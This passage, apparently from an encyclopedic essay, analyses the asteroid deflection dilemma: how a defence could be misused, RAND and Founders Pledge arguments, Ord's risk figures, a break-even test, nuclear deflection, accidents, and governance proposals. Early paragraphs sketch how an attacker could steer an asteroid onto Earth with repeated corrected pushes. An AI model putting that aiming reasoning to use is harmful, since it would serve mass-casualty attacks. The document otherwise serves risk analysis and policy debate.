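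An attacker could remove most of this obstacle by herding the asteroid with repeated corrections, just as a defender could. Suppose each push can be wrong by up to 40 per cent, about the uncertainty in DART's. The first push leaves the asteroid at most 40 Earth radii off target. If the attacker measures the new orbit after each push and corrects it, the maximum error falls to 16 Earth radii, then 6.4, 2.6 and 1. Five pushes are enough to hit Earth, and about a dozen would reduce the error to 10 km.

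Measurement need not limit accuracy either. RAND reports that the network used to navigate deep-space probes can measure velocity to about 0.1 mm per second, or one part in 10,000 of a push of 1 metre per second. RAND's preferred targeting method was a long series of corrections, made by a machine on the asteroid that would throw out tens of thousands of small loads of rock. The added control would be worth the extra effort.

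Corrections still take time, and late ones need harder pushes. They may also be difficult for the asteroids most tempting to an attacker. Lu and his colleagues simulated 10,000 asteroids on course for Earth and found that some needed at most a tenth of the typical push. Most of these would pass close to a planet before the impact, which would magnify a small change in their orbit. The pass would also magnify small errors in the measured orbit, so these asteroids are the hardest to identify as impactors, and an attacker would have the same trouble predicting their paths.

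The asymmetry therefore protects a particular city much better than it protects Earth as a whole. It also offers some protection against hackers. Founders Pledge considers a group that takes over a deflection test and tries to steer the asteroid into Earth, and replies that a system built only to deflect may not be accurate enough. Sabotage is easier because it requires no aiming. If an asteroid were already on a collision course, a doomsday cult would only need to disable the deflection mission, though such an opportunity would be exceedingly rare.

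### Asteroids as military weapons

An attacker who can hit Earth with an asteroid still needs a reason to use one. RAND asked whether asteroids could serve as a deterrent, as nuclear weapons do, and ruled out anything larger than 1 km because nobody would believe a threat to cause a mass extinction. That leaves objects from tens to a few hundred metres across. A rocky asteroid 300 m across, arriving at 20 km per second, releases about 2,000 megatons. Founders Pledge reproduces figures from Deudney that give 4 million megatons for asteroids of 100 to 300 m, which cannot be right for one impact. The smaller objects release about as much energy as bombs that governments already have.

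Finding such an asteroid would be fairly easy. RAND calculated that a state able to divert anything passing within the Moon's distance would have suitable opportunities every few weeks or months. Using it as a weapon would be harder, because at least several months would pass between the decision and the impact, and in that time the enemy might force the attacker to give up. A government would have to convince its opponents that it would stay committed to an irreversible act through months of second thoughts and political change.

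RAND also thought the cost prohibitive. It compared the necessary infrastructure with a proposed system of solar power stations in space, priced at $254 billion in 1999 dollars. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, and chemical and biological weapons are cheaper still. RAND concluded that asteroid weapons would probably remain science fiction.

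These estimates assume an attacker in a hurry who starts with very little. For an asteroid that would pass halfway to the Moon, RAND gives a required velocity change of at least several tens of metres per second, which corresponds to a lead time of about a month. With ten years, the lead-time formula gives about 0.2 metres per second, several hundred times less. A nuclear power with its own rockets also wouldn't need to build an industry in space. RAND makes a good case that nobody would create asteroid weapons from scratch, but Sagan and Ostro worried about someone misusing an existing defence, after others had paid most of the cost.

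Founders Pledge adds that an asteroid can be used only once, would devastate friends as well as enemies, and is difficult to hide. It would also move slowly enough to give the target time to push it away. Even a very fast asteroid, travelling at 240,000 miles per hour, would need 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth.

Noticing a diverted asteroid and pushing it back both require preparation. According to Nautilus, surveys concentrate on discovering new objects and do not routinely check whether the roughly 30,000 known ones have changed course. Someone must also have a spacecraft ready, and perhaps nobody would if the world had followed Sagan and Ostro's advice. One of the better arguments for preparing a defence is that it would protect against misuse as well as natural impacts. The attacker would still have some advantages, however. Their spacecraft would already be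 at the asteroid, and they could break the asteroid into pieces that are harder to deflect.

### Attackers who want mass death

Most of the military objections do not apply to somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible. Such a person does not care that an asteroid is indiscriminate, needs only one, and has no demands to negotiate. RAND set aside asteroids over 1 km as too destructive to be useful, but these are the ones Sagan and Ostro feared.

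Founders Pledge accepts that some people want to destroy the world, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, but argues that they have easier options. Anyone able to move a large asteroid alone could probably make simpler weapons of mass destruction, and contagious biological weapons would cost far less. A cult could hardly run a deep-space programme for years without attracting attention. A state could, but few governments want to destroy a world that includes their own country.

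Sagan and Ostro replied in part that they knew of no other way for a small number of nuclear weapons to destroy global civilisation. An asteroid would therefore give a dictator with a modest arsenal a new capability, but would add much less for one with thousands of warheads. Biological weapons might have a similar reach, but their effects are harder to predict. The remaining danger comes from the very small group of people who control a state's space programme, want mass death, and can keep enough of their staff obedient or deceived until the asteroid arrives.

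### If people settle space

That group could grow if people lived beyond Earth. In *Dark Skies* (2020), a book against expansion into space, Deudney argues that asteroid bombardment is more plausible after successful colonisation than among states confined to Earth. As Founders Pledge summarises his reasoning, a settlement on Mars could attack Earth without suffering the climatic effects. Settlers might by then routinely move asteroids for mining, so they would have the equipment and the skill. Mars is also closer to the main asteroid belt and has weaker gravity, which would give the settlers a military advantage over Earth and make mutual deterrence less stable.

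Founders Pledge agrees that the danger might rise but still considers asteroid weapons unlikely. Political divisions could fall within Earth and Mars rather than between them, and a Martian government might prefer seizing Earth's resources to ruining them. Defenders would have better telescopes and deflection systems of their own. A civilisation with enough energy to redirect asteroids at will could probably build reusable beam weapons that strike at almost the speed of light.

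The comparison with beam weapons is less convincing than the rest because it assumes that both sides design their weapons for war. Deudney's settlers would already own machines for moving asteroids and might use them as weapons because they were available. But his argument depends on independent, hostile settlements that do not yet exist, so it has little bearing on whether governments should test or build a defence now.

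## Toby Ord and later writers on weighing the two risks

Deudney's hostile settlements lie far in the future, if they come at all, but the philosopher Toby Ord considered the coming century. He discusses the dilemma briefly in *The Precipice* (2020), his book about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Ord writes that people could send an asteroid into Earth by accident, for example while capturing it for mining, or deliberately, in a war or an attempt to end civilisation. He considers such an impact "extremely unlikely" but adds that it "may still be the bigger risk". This is possible because the surveys that Sagan and Ostro wanted have gone well, and the natural risk for this century now looks very small.

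### What the surveys changed

Ord's book gives a 1 in 6,000 chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across will hit Earth in an average century, close to the odds Sagan and Ostro used. Astronomers had found about 95 per cent of the estimated 920 asteroids of this size, and none was on course to hit within a hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5 per cent, which lowers the chance of an impact in the next century to 1 in 120,000.

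For asteroids of 10 km or more, the average risk of an impact is 1 in 1.5 million per century. In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Ord said that astronomers think there are four near Earth and that they have found them all. He put the risk for the next century at no more than a hundredth of the average, or 1 in 150 million.

Estimates of the share of asteroids already found still differ. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) gives 95 per cent for kilometre-sized asteroids, 40 per cent between 140 m and 1 km, and 10 per cent between 45 and 140 m. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites only 88 per cent above 1 km. The remaining risk depends on the share still missing, and if that is 12 per cent rather than 5, the risk for the next century is 1 in 50,000. Surveys favour bright objects on fairly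 round orbits close to the plane of Earth's orbit, so the missing asteroids aren't a random sample.

ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* reports 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids, with discoveries in 2026 a few hundred behind the previous year's. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey should speed up discovery. In the simulations in *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025), the survey finds 72 per cent of near-Earth objects larger than 140 m. In October 2026, NASA was still developing NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed for the same search (NASA 2026).

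### The break-even test

A deflection programme lowers the total risk only if the natural risk it removes exceeds the human-caused risk it adds:

N × s > H

N is the natural risk of impact that remains after the surveys, s is the share of those impacts the programme would prevent, and H is the increase in human-caused risk. N and H must cover the same period and the same severity of disaster.

With the 1994 odds and a perfect defence (s = 1), H must stay below 1 in 5,000 per century. With Ord's figure for the remaining risk, it must stay below 1 in 120,000, which is 24 times stricter. If eight usable asteroids pass each century, as in the earlier example, the tolerable chance of successful misuse for each one falls from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in a million. Successful surveys therefore weaken the case for building a defence, even if they don't make misuse more likely.

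No defence would be perfect, and building one early helps only against impacts that a later one would fail to stop. Those are the impacts with too little warning to build a defence but enough to use one. If they made up a quarter of the total, H would have to stay below 1 in 480,000.

H also includes only the risk that the programme adds. Other people will build rockets and warheads anyway, and a system that could push back a diverted asteroid might even make H negative. Ord's remark instead compares the total human-caused risk with the total natural risk. A particular programme could still be worthwhile even if human-caused impacts are the bigger danger, provided most of that danger would exist without it.

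Nobody has measured H. The Founders Pledge arguments that asteroids would make poor weapons and be hard to aim are good reasons to think H is small, but it would have to be extremely small to pass this test. Few political forecasts covering a hundred years are reliable enough to tell whether a probability is above or below 1 in 120,000.

### Regional disaster, global catastrophe and extinction

The balance between the two risks depends on the size of the asteroid. In the table, the figures for objects under 1 km come from *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes*, which estimates roughly one such impact every 10,000 years. The remaining risk is that rate multiplied by the 60 per cent of these objects not yet found. The other rows use Ord's figures.

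| Diameter | Likely harm | Risk in an average century | Share found | Remaining risk, next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m to 1 km | Regional to continental devastation | 1 in 100 | 40% | 1 in 170 |
| 1 to 10 km | Global catastrophe | 1 in 6,000 | 95% | 1 in 120,000 |
| 10 km or more | Mass extinction, perhaps including humans | 1 in 1.5 million | Over 99% | Under 1 in 150 million |

The limit on H is about 700 times looser for regional disasters than for global ones, which strengthens the case for keeping a few impactors ready. The dilemma is hardest for asteroids one to a few kilometres across, which are big enough to threaten civilisation but small enough for nuclear explosions to deflect.

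The dilemma hardly arises for the largest asteroids. One point that Wiblin and colleagues took from Ord's book is that no deflection method yet proposed would work on an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction, so nobody could use these methods to aim one at Earth either.

Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at one in a million. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out, he meant such figures to show only the right order of magnitude. His estimate is lower than 1 in 120,000 because humanity would probably recover from most impacts of 1 to 10 km. Using it in the break-even test requires discounting human-caused impacts in the same way, since humanity would probably recover from most of those too.

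Ord accepts NASA's usual statement that comets are about a hundred times less likely to hit Earth than asteroids, but says that the two are about equally likely among objects more than 10 km across. Because astronomers have all but ruled out an impact by an asteroid of that size this century, comets pose nearly all the remaining natural risk of an impact this large. A defence against them would have to be the strong, quick kind that offers the most opportunities for misuse.

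### Methods too crude to aim

Ord suggests that, to keep H low, it might be best to pursue deflection methods such as nuclear explosions, which are powerful enough to knock an asteroid off course but not precise enough to aim it at a particular country. The EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, lists his related recommendation for research into deflecting objects over 1 km across, perhaps restricted to methods that nobody could weaponise.

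Crude deflection methods would discourage a government that wanted to destroy one enemy and spare everyone else. They would do little to stop someone who wanted mass death, because repeated explosions could steer an asteroid accurately enough to hit somewhere on Earth. Sagan and Ostro's example of misuse, the diversion of 1991 OA, relied entirely on nuclear explosions.

Ord's suggestion also leaves out strength, which determines how many harmless asteroids an attacker could reach. Nuclear explosions are the strongest method available. A gravity tractor is far more accurate but too weak to move a large asteroid, which makes it harder to misuse for a global catastrophe but also unable to prevent one. *Research into the dual-use risks of asteroid safety* proposes studying which defensive techniques could be developed without similar progress in offensive ones. Such a study would have to consider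 strength and accuracy together.

### The danger of the explosives themselves

Nuclear devices kept for asteroids could also make war on Earth more likely. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, has become more doubtful about them. In *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?* (2015), he wrote that at first glance a stockpile reserved for asteroids and comets should not interfere with disarmament, and that the idea merited serious consideration.

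Four years later, Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, compared how nuclear explosives would affect the risks of asteroid collision and war. If other deflection methods are available, the explosives may be necessary only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are very rare. Their effect on war is much harder to estimate. A deflection programme might slow disarmament or make more nuclear devices available for use in a conflict. In an early example of the effect on disarmament, *Scientific American* described a NASA report on deflection as a counterargument to abolishing nuclear weapons.

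Yet fewer nuclear weapons might not mean less war. Nuclear weapons make major wars more destructive but may also deter them. Baum's paper therefore reaches no firm conclusion. In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he judges, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection will tend to increase the total risk.

A rough calculation shows why the effect on war matters. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war as harmful as a 1 km impact is 1 in 100 this century. A perfect asteroid defence would remove a risk of only 1 in 120,000, so it would have no net benefit if it also raised the chance of war by one part in 1,200. If it lowered that chance by the same proportion, through stronger deterrence, the benefit would double. Nobody can forecast the effects of a weapons programme that precisely, but the calculation supports Baum's later argument, in *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk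 in Planetary Defense Decisions*, that planners should include the risk of violent conflict when they choose a defence.

### Accidents and partial deflections

People could also cause an impact without meaning to. Kyle Laskowski, Ben Harack and Alana Watson discussed the danger in a 2019 poster for Vision of Earth, a research project. They expect companies to bring asteroids closer to Earth for their metals, and for water, fuel and radiation shielding that would be expensive to launch from the ground. Governments might also want military bases on them. An asteroid kept near Earth could become a target, and an attack or a clumsy attempt to deflect it could shatter it and send fragments into Earth.

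An ordinary defence mission could also go wrong. An asteroid that misses Earth may come back, and Earth's gravity bends its path as it goes by. If it passes through one of the small regions astronomers call keyholes, the bend will put it on course to hit Earth on a later return. Defenders therefore have to steer the asteroid clear of keyholes as well as Earth.

A push that is too weak creates a different problem, because it moves the impact point instead of making the asteroid miss Earth. When astronomers are unsure of an asteroid's path, the places it might hit form a narrow band across the globe, which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory called a "risk corridor" in an exercise about an imaginary asteroid 140 to 260 m across. The largest uncertainty is usually in the arrival time. A push along the orbit also changes the arrival time, so it moves the impact point along much the same band until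 the push is large enough for the asteroid to miss.

Suppose a mission aims to move an asteroid by 15,000 km but delivers only a tenth of the planned push. The asteroid shifts by 1,500 km, roughly the distance from London to Warsaw, and still hits Earth. With a gravity tractor, the impact point would move slowly across countries for years, and if the spacecraft broke down, the asteroid could hit people who were not originally in danger. Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, called this the "real deflection dilemma". Unlike Sagan's version, it doesn't require anyone to misuse the technology, and it could arise whenever someone deflects an asteroid that is on course to hit Earth.

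These accidents weaken Ord's case for imprecise methods. Such methods make it harder for an attacker to target a particular country, but they also make it harder for a defender to avoid a keyhole or to assure people along the corridor that the asteroid won't hit them.

### Proposals for control

The Vision of Earth poster sets out a series of rules, each added to the ones before:

1. Every country continuously shares its data on asteroid orbits.
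2. The United Nations receives the details of every mission that interacts with an asteroid.
3. Nobody steers an asteroid larger than 20 m onto a path that meets Earth's future position.
4. Nobody brings one closer than a high lunar orbit.
5. An inspectorate similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance.

Later steps would pool all monitoring and defence and finally create an enforcement body that no country could veto. The 20 m limit is about the size of the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, with the energy of 500,000 tons of TNT, according to *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025).

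Sharing data is probably the most useful of these measures for the effort involved. Public orbits would let the deceived staff in Sagan's scenario check whether they were saving the world, and would warn everyone else. The third rule is harder to apply to a real defence. If an asteroid already on course for Earth is deflected slowly, its new paths will also meet Earth until the deflection is nearly complete. The rule would therefore need an exception for emergencies, which an attacker could falsely claim.

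Deudney and others have proposed that only an international consortium of spacefaring states should deflect asteroids. This could reduce suspicion, and it could give the countries along a risk corridor a say if they were admitted. The Aerospace Corporation (2021), an American research organisation, expects that some threatened countries will be unable to deflect an asteroid themselves. It suggests that members of a joint agency keep sensitive technology in separate national compartments and that others contribute money or logistics. The compartments would protect military secrets but make it harder for partners to see what a spacecraft could do.

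Founders Pledge lists further options, including a ban on highly manoeuvrable deflection systems and minimum distances for asteroid mining. It doesn't recommend that donors fund any of them. It prefers work on arms control in general, because nobody can predict which space weapons will matter.

### Moorhouse's revision

The case for such rules depends partly on how soon misuse might become possible, and Fin Moorhouse changed his mind about that. He wrote the profile of space governance for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, while working at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Ord also worked as a researcher. Both men mention the dilemma only briefly in their works. Founders Pledge quotes Moorhouse's earlier statement that deliberate deflection "could pose the greatest threat to Earth from space this century". The profile was changed on 4 December 2024, after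 Founders Pledge had criticised this view.

The revised version, 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, says that neither deliberate nor accidental deflection is likely to become a significant threat in the near term. Moorhouse credits Christian Ruhl, who wrote the Founders Pledge study, with persuading him. He still quotes Sagan and Ostro's warning and suggests that countries agree on a monitoring network or require liability insurance. Insurance would work better for mining accidents than for deliberate attacks, because a premium would not deter someone who wants to end civilisation.

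The revision doesn't contradict Ord. Moorhouse's earlier claim compared misuse with other threats from space, while the new claim is only that misuse is unlikely to be a significant threat soon. The profile also describes this century's natural asteroid risk as very low, so the risk of misuse could be insignificant and still exceed it.

### Other dual-use technologies

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute lists other projects that might reduce one catastrophic risk while increasing another, including nuclear power, advanced AI and releasing particles into the stratosphere to cool the climate. 80,000 Hours compares asteroid deflection with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to prepare for natural outbreaks. The break-even test applies to all of these, provided it counts only the benefits and dangers that would not exist without the project.

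Asteroid defence is unusual because detection is easy to separate from intervention. A telescope can't move an asteroid, although its catalogue might help someone who can. Governments can therefore pay for surveys without settling the argument about deflection, and Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* could assess detection alone. The two can't be separated in gain-of-function research, because a laboratory that makes a virus more infectious to learn which mutations to watch for has already created the dangerous virus.

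Asteroid deflection is also unusually well suited to delay, because the natural risk hardly changes from one century to the next and there will probably be decades of warning before a large asteroid hits. Postponing nuclear power, by contrast, can mean more greenhouse gas emissions every year. But waiting keeps the option of asteroid defence open only if someone maintains the telescopes and rockets and learns how asteroids respond to a push, for example through more tests with small impactors.
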